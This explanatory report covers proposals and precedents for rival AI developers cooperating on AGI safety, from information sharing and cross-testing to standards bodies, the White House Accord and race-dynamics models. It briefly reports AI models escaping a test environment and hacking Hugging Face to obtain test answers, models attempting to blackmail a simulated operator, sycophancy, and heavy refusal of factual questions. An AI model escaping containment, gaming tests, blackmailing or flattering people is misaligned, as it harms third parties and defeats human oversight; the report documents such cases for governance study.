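# Joint international development of AGI: precedents, designs and the conditions for trust between rivals

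## What would it mean to develop AGI jointly?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Developing it jointly would mean that companies or governments now competing to build it would instead work together in a single organisation that they jointly fund and control. Nobody has set up such an organisation, but rivals do cooperate in looser ways, and researchers have proposed designs for closer cooperation.

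Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term AGI, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). People still define it differently. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system that can do nearly any cognitive task a human can. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They tried to measure this by splitting general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and adapting human psychological tests to each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both Hassabis's and Hendrycks's definitions,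 arguing that human cognition is not general.

The definition of AGI matters because some of the arrangements below would begin only when AGI is near, and partners who measure different things will disagree about when that is. For example, a system could do most paid office work, and so meet OpenAI's definition, while failing at cognitive tasks that nobody pays for.

A frontier developer is a company or state body, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models of its day. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to this work: data, algorithms and compute, meaning the chips and computing time needed to train and run a model. During training, thousands of specialised chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it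 responds. Anyone who copies the weights of a trained model has the model without paying to train it. Compute is much harder to copy or hide, because chips are physical and countable, a few firms dominate their supply, and a large cluster of them draws a lot of power. Sharing weights is therefore a serious risk for a developer, but if it promises to limit its compute, others have some hope of checking.

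The usual argument for cooperation is that competition discourages caution. Safety work takes time and compute that a developer could use to make its model more capable, and a developer that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. Every company might prefer that all of them take care, yet each might still decide that being the first to do so is too risky.

Anthropic's recent history fits this pattern. Under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also argued that some protections for later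 models might be impossible for any company acting alone, citing a report by the research institute RAND that found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing model weights is "currently not possible".

It is less clear how much competition has weakened safety. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, criticises the change but stresses that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. Anthropic instead gave up a promise about the future. Competition can also raise standards. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, an effect that Anthropic calls a "race to the top". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, credits competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Yet OpenAI also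 complained that caution put it at a disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a sealed-off training environment.

### Degrees of collaboration

The shallowest form of cooperation is exchanging information, for instance about accidents and near misses. Each partner gives up the ability to keep its failures secret. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common incident reporting.

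Developers can also test each other's models. Each partner gives up control over who looks for faults in its product and lets a competitor's employees do it. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to such a deal in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

Under common standards and audits, several developers accept the same rules and let outsiders check that they follow them. Each gives up the freedom to write its own rules and to judge alone whether it has kept them. Outside auditing already exists at individual companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, are to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. That arrangement is between one developer and its assessors, whereas a common standard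 would hold rival developers to the same test.

In pooled safety research, staff from several developers work on the same problems. Each developer gives up some of its scarce researchers' time and whatever commercial edge it had from being safer than the others. It may also have to show outsiders models that it would rather keep private.

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A partner that slows down gives up the chance to take or extend a lead. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and days later OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

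OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 gives an idea of what an agreement on pacing would have to contain. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. A model with a perplexity of ten does no better, on average, than an even guess among ten possible next words, and a lower score is better. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the proposal leaves out the parts on which rivals would find it hardest to agree. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the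 first threshold should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The deepest form is co-development, in which the partners build one model together. Each gives up sole ownership of the weights and the final say over how the model is trained and released. If the cooperation breaks down, a partner may be left with only a share in the joint model, whereas in all the shallower forms it would still have a model of its own.

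This ordering is rough, because "depth" covers both lost secrecy and lost freedom of action. Pacing could cost a company a lot of money but reveal few of its secrets, whereas pooled research might expose its weights while costing it very little.

### Projects, treaties and regulators

A joint AGI project, or consortium, is an organisation that builds AI systems, with staff, compute and a budget. A treaty is a set of promises between states, which may go on building separately within whatever limits they accept. A regulator writes and enforces rules for systems that other people build. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same distinction. It sorts what international bodies could do about AI into two families, one covering research, development and diffusion of the technology and the other covering rulemaking and enforcement.

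*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, includes two proposals that show the difference between developing AI jointly and agreeing on rules for it. One is for a joint project under American leadership, modelled on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. The other is for a convention to draft treaties, which the United States would call once AI crossed defined capability thresholds, while pausing its frontier development for a month. Such a convention might produce many rules without producing any shared AI.

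The forms can depend on one another. Governments would probably need a treaty to found a large project, and some designs would also use the treaty to shut down the project's competitors. For example, under a 2023 proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Companies can be partners in a project or sign up to voluntary standards, but they cannot conclude a treaty.

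### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

Proposals to put a dangerous technology under joint control are older than the AI industry. After the Second World War, American officials proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which Ho and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI. The best-known commitment of this sort by an AI company is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", and that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

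The wording leaves nearly everything to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI would have to decide whether the rival had the right values and took enough care, and forecast its success at a goal that the two might define differently. OpenAI left the details of "assisting" to case-by-case agreements, so the word could cover anything from advice to handing over staff and compute. The rival has no obligations under the clause and might not want the help.

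Whether the promise still stands is open to dispute. The charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, and the company's earlier post *Planning for AGI and beyond* had presented the clause as one way it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. But in April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles that do not include the promise, and in June OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by those five. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside.

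That conclusion rests on an omission, since Altman neither mentions the clause nor withdraws it. But what he does write also supports it. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". The charter describes a point at which OpenAI would leave the race, whereas Altman describes it cooperating for a time and then continuing to build. Although the promise remains in the charter, a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

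### Four institutional models

A company's promise does not create an institution. Around 2019, researchers and commentators began to call for one, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. In 2023, Ho and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorted the possible institutions into four idealised models.

| Model | Task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
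|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little existing science; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; International Atomic Energy Agency | AI changes faster than standards; states may not join |
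| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and spread access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the international nuclear fuel bank | Dangerous uses spread along with useful ones; poor infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct safety research on a large scale | CERN; the ITER fusion experiment | Access to models; loss of researchers from AI companies |

The Frontier AI Collaborative is the closest of the four to a joint AGI project, though it might never train a model. Because frontier systems cost so much, Ho and colleagues suggest a partnership of governments and companies that could fund new systems or contract for access to existing ones, much as Gavi negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries. The partnership would serve people whom commercial developers neglect, for example by supporting their languages or charging less. A more ambitious aim would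 be to ease competition between states. Countries could earn membership by accepting stricter rules at home, and a state with a share in the Collaborative's technology would have less to fear from falling behind.

The two purposes face different problems. Access alone will do little for people who lack electricity, training or local software firms, and Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative would work better than other kinds of development aid. The problem with the ambitious version is that a system powerful enough to defend its members against dangerous AI would itself be dangerous in the wrong hands, and the Collaborative exists to share it widely. Ho and colleagues suggest tight control over the movement of weights, and perhaps excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, but those may well be the states whose rivalry the project was meant to calm. The paper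 rates "develop frontier AI" as possibly serving three of four goals of international governance and not serving the fourth.

The AI Safety Project would conduct safety research rather than co-develop AGI. It would have its own compute and engineers, obtain models through agreements with leading developers, and recruit top researchers to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Companies may do too little of this work on their own because the findings benefit everyone, including those who didn't fund them. The Project would not have to be intergovernmental, and Ho and colleagues expect that the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would need to start it.

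One objection to a separate institute is that it would draw safety researchers away from the people who build the models, and they may do their best work alongside them. Joint appointments would help with that. Giving researchers access to models is a harder problem, because a visitor could copy the weights, clone a model from its outputs or learn enough about its training to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues respond by distinguishing kinds of research by the access they need. Developing tests for dangerous behaviour often requires only sending a model queries and reading its replies. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, requires the weights but can often use older, less sensitive models. Companies that do not trust one another could therefore pool a good deal of research, though some of it would be kept away from the newest systems, where the risks are likely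 to be greatest.

Sastry and colleagues later divided the idea of a "CERN for AI" in a similar way. It could be a shared computing cluster for any large research project, or specialise in frontier models, safety, or public goods such as medical research. They suggest that rival states might risk the frontier version because each could contribute a little, watch what the others do and then contribute more. The larger the common investment grows, the less likely a partner is to be hiding a project of similar size. They also warn that there is no widespread agreement on how to govern such a body, and that in the worst case an oppressive government could capture it.

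The reassurance about hidden projects holds only while advanced AI stays expensive. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a partner could secretly reproduce a four-year-old frontier model for about a hundredth of its original cost, and the others could not tell from the size of its contribution to the common project.

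## What safety work have rival AI companies done together?

Rival AI companies have exchanged some safety information since 2023, and in 2025 two of them tested each other's models. Cooperation became a public issue in 2026, after AI models at several companies got out of their test environments. The leading developers have since called for a slower pace of development, begun to plan a common standards body and signed an accord at the White House, but much of this is still only a promise.

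### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as investing in cybersecurity and reporting publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then announced a joint body called the Frontier Model Forum, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined the following year.

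The Forum publishes papers on good practice, including how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and what a developer's safety policy should contain. It also helped set up a fund for outside safety researchers, which began with more than $10 million from the members and several philanthropies. Members don't have to follow the papers or show one another their models.

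In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities in frontier models. One such vulnerability is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Jailbreaks that work on one company's model often work on another's, so a warning can be very useful to a rival and do the sender little harm. The agreement doesn't require members to share model weights or training methods, which they compete on. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the members tell one another or whether any has held back an embarrassing failure.

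### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and o4-mini. The testers used the paid interface that is open to any software developer. Each company also relaxed some of its models' safeguards, such as filters that would have disrupted the tests by blocking dangerous requests. Neither company handed over weights or gave the other access to unreleased models.

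OpenAI tested how well the Claude models followed instructions, resisted jailbreaks and avoided making things up, and whether they schemed, meaning deceived people in pursuit of a hidden goal. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request, but they were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. Without web access, they declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and gave more false answers. Declining is safer only when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

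Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations designed to elicit misbehavior, such as helping a criminal or undermining human oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more readily than Claude did, including requests for help with bioweapons or terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator.

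The results aren't a ranking of the models, and OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models far better than its rival's and had designed its tests with its own in mind. But the exercise made public some findings that the companies might have preferred to keep private. Anthropic reported that an OpenAI model matched or beat its own on alignment, and OpenAI let Anthropic publish that two of OpenAI's most widely used models would help with attacks. OpenAI responded that GPT-5, released in the meantime, did better on sycophancy, false answers and misuse.

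The companies remained commercial rivals during the tests. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI had broken its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The two companies nearly agreed to more testing in 2026, but the 2025 exercise remains the only one of its kind whose results both have published in full.

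### The July 2026 statement

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed-off test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

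On 28 July, staff of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, perhaps faster than people can understand or control.

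The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of slowing down later, with a third party's help. Experts similarly explained the appeal to government by saying that an outside body could hold all the companies to the same rules and check that they were slowing down.

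This was fairly limited cooperation between companies. The signatories shared an opinion, and most were employees who could not commit their employers to anything. But it showed that people at more than one company were concerned about the pace of AI, which made it harder to dismiss later proposals as a trick by whichever company made them.

The government they were appealing to had already begun to intervene in an improvised way. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) describes how the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and left with a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan reports that the administration kept the details private,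 which annoyed smaller developers.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the July statement and called for a slowdown to begin. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it had become better at helping to build its successors. Amodei also thought that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable and no better aligned. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet. Since milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, he wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had been its own.

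Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to align and safeguard their models. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like that of an employee, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
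3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require the same of other developers. It thus offered to show outsiders, but not its competitors, how it trains and tests its models. Only the second step would require rivals to give up some freedom of action together. Amodei made no commitment for Anthropic alone on that step, and he noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

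His case also depends on what developers would do with the time. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models can do both. He believes that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reason to slow down now, but it leaves open how much time is enough and who should decide whether developers have used it well.

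Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, supported the idea of slowing down. But Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of AI destroying humanity "irresponsible".

### Talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for weeks. He compared the work to airlines helping one another with safety and saw no need for an antitrust exemption, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment.

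The three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. This timing suggests that the essay did not prompt the talks. OpenAI traced the idea to Hassabis, who had proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money because the organisation would need to attract excellent engineers and run large-scale tests, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

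It is unclear what the companies have shared in these talks. Lehane confirmed that they were working together, but that could mean anything from discussing a new institution to exchanging unpublished research. The standards body is the only product of the talks that is publicly known in any detail.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Late in September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up the body themselves, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. That sounds more modest than Hassabis's proposal, in which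 the organisation would test models itself. Certifying auditors takes much less compute than testing models, but the body would have to rely on tests run by others.

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory body, meaning that the industry pays for it and it governs its own members. But American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels generally can't continue that business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

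The planned AI authority would have nothing comparable. Developers would not be legally required to join, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave and keep training models. The companies have not said what penalties the authority could impose. It might still influence developers indirectly if outsiders such as large customers or insurers insisted on certified audits.

The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. The industry-only version therefore seems to be their second choice.

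The authority's membership is also unclear. The three companies behind the plan are the leading American developers, and smaller firms have already objected to those companies writing rules for everyone. The founders had hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had discussed well-known candidates for chief executive. By early December they had not announced a launch, a list of members or agreed standards.

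### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the accord isn't limited to systems beyond human ability. Some reports, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, call the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

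The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The first is internal controls, which a company uses to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including their potential use in cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and to make sure that they don't hack into other systems. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work, and the third is an external auditor or evaluator that checks this independently. The fourth is a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

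The September text set no dates. In October, the White House task force responsible for the accord adopted its charter, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December, task force members met the six companies (with xAI now listed under SpaceX) and agreed on deadlines.

| Layer of control | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
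| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The companies have some room to do very little. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim" to convene their board committees. The "minimum internal standards" are internal to each company, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards.

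The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the December deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary. Without a known penalty, the deadlines are perhaps best understood as public targets, though missing one could still embarrass a company.

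Under the accord's four layers, each company monitors itself, hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. No signatory has a right to see another's models, audit reports or incident records. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, but the accord doesn't provide for that. The only cooperation in it is a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If those meetings produced a common standard, auditors could apply it at all six companies, and a company could learn something from a rival having passed.

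Supporters of the accord disagreed about what it had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text is compatible with both views, since it allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, considers the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

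The accord's signatories include Meta, xAI and Nvidia, none of which is among the authority's three founders. Meta and xAI train frontier models, and Nvidia supplies most of the industry's advanced chips. Huang's signature is notable because he had attacked the warnings about AI only two weeks earlier, though the accord was easier to sign because it contains no call to slow down. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

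In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed another set of promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after King Charles III invited AI companies and others to a meeting in Scotland. The principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether they are binding. They are also much more general than the accord, and none is as easy to check as whether a company has hired an auditor.

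### Objections to self-regulation

The most detailed criticism of Amodei's plan is about who would run it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous and that Amodei is sincere. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. In his view, each part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which could revise any part that became inconvenient. He would rather have government set the rules and hold companies liable for the harm they cause.

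Anthropic's record gives some support to the worry about revision, since in February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training under certain conditions. Karpf's broader claim, that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, is less convincing. Amodei asks governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other developers, and he proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Karpf answers that Amodei favours regulation only when it requires rivals to do what Anthropic already does. That may be true, but a company that has already adopted a safeguard will nearly always gain when the law imposes it on competitors, whether or not the safeguard is good, so lawmakers would still have to judge each rule on its merits.

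Karpf also doubts that voluntary evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at an AI company would sit beside people who earn far more for similar work, and Karpf expects many of them to eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. This objection also applies to the White House Accord, because each signatory chooses and pays its own auditor. Certification by the planned authority might help, but the audited companies would have founded it.

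Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. Cohere has released the weights of some of its models for others to download. Gomez says he wants guardrails too, but the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect.

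Rules can keep competitors out even if nobody intends them to. Testing a model before release and paying a certified auditor take a tiny share of a large company's budget, but might force a small one to delay a product or give it up. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it after an accident, so it may also be unable to meet standards written for models that customers can reach only through their developer. A rule that every model must remain under its developer's control would in effect forbid open release. That might be justified for the most dangerous systems, but companies that sell access to closed models have an obvious interest in whether such a rule is adopted.

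The companies have replied to some of this. Lehane said it is "better to try to work together to prioritize safety" and that other industries have long done so. He also said OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risks, so it isn't asking for self-regulation in place of law. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of using safety to capture its regulators, but says it has advocated regulation anyway. Hassabis argues for industry money on the practical ground that few other sources could pay for the engineers and compute. In these replies, none of the three explains how a company like Cohere would get a vote.

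In September, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Stan also counts the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among its critics. But the administration had failed to agree on the federally overseen version of the standards body, and Claims Journal reported in mid-September that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the end of the year. For now, the choice has been between voluntary rules and hardly any common rules. That is a reason to accept voluntary rules as a stopgap, but not to let those who write them decide who may compete.

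### How deep the cooperation goes

Rival developers have exchanged information and tested each other's models, the two shallowest degrees of collaboration, and are trying to reach the third, common standards and audits. The Forum's agreement covers information exchange. The only published exercise in testing each other's models involved two companies and models that were already on sale. The companies have promised to hire auditors but have not yet agreed on what the auditors should test.

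Rivals have done little else together. The Forum's members have funded outside safety research, but no group of rivals has announced a standing joint safety team with access to each member's newest models. Pacing has many supporters, but the companies have no agreement on it. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's later delay in training its next model were unilateral decisions. No two of these rivals have announced plans to build a frontier model together.

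The companies' public commitments have also grown much faster than their access to one another. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other test its models with some safeguards relaxed and publish the results. The accord has three times as many signatories, but it does not require them to show rivals anything.

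## Why would a leading developer join, and why would it refuse?

A leading developer gives up more than its rivals by cooperating because it could lose its lead. It might still join if it fears an accident more than it values being first, and if it expects the others to be as careful as it is. Researchers have built simple models of when these conditions would be enough. In autumn 2026 two leading companies slowed down on their own, which allows a rough check of the models.

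### Racing for first place

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

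A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it first and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one race in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at:

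s = μ / (e × n)

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI, teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities each choose a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, which is full safety. Here μ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety, n is the number of teams, and e is the enmity between them. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero. These numbers are far too neat to be forecasts, but they show why a joint project might help. It would reduce the number of teams and give former rivals a stake in the same success. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers and joint projects for both reasons.

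Surprisingly, information can make the race in this model more dangerous. When every team knows every other's capability, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. With a big enough lead it takes full precautions, because the second team would have to run too much risk to catch it. In a close race it skips some precautions to stay ahead. For the two teams above, knowing each other's capability raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

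This complicates the case for having rivals inspect each other's work, since an inspection might reveal that the race is close. But inspection may also build trust. If openness halved the enmity between the two teams, the chance of disaster would be about 42%, which is lower than if they knew nothing and were fully hostile.

### When does care pay?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from a less dramatic race, which may have no finishing line. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety. The companies can go on competing in everything else. Five conditions make this more likely:

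- **High trust:** each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** all of them do well if all take care.
- **Low exposure:** a company that takes care alone loses little.
- **Low advantage:** a company that rushes alone gains little.
- **Shared downside:** all of them do badly if all rush.

To see how the conditions interact, suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or rush. The table gives A's gain first and B's second.

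| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **A rushes** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by being careful and 9 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 3 by rushing. A therefore rushes whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 3, when both could have had 6 by being careful.

Trust alone doesn't help here, because A gains by rushing even if it is certain that B will be careful. It gains 3 in that case, compared with 2 if it is certain that B will rush. Trust starts to matter once something cuts the reward for rushing alone. If customers avoided careless developers and a lone rusher got only 5, A would do better to be careful whenever it was more than two-thirds sure that B would be too.

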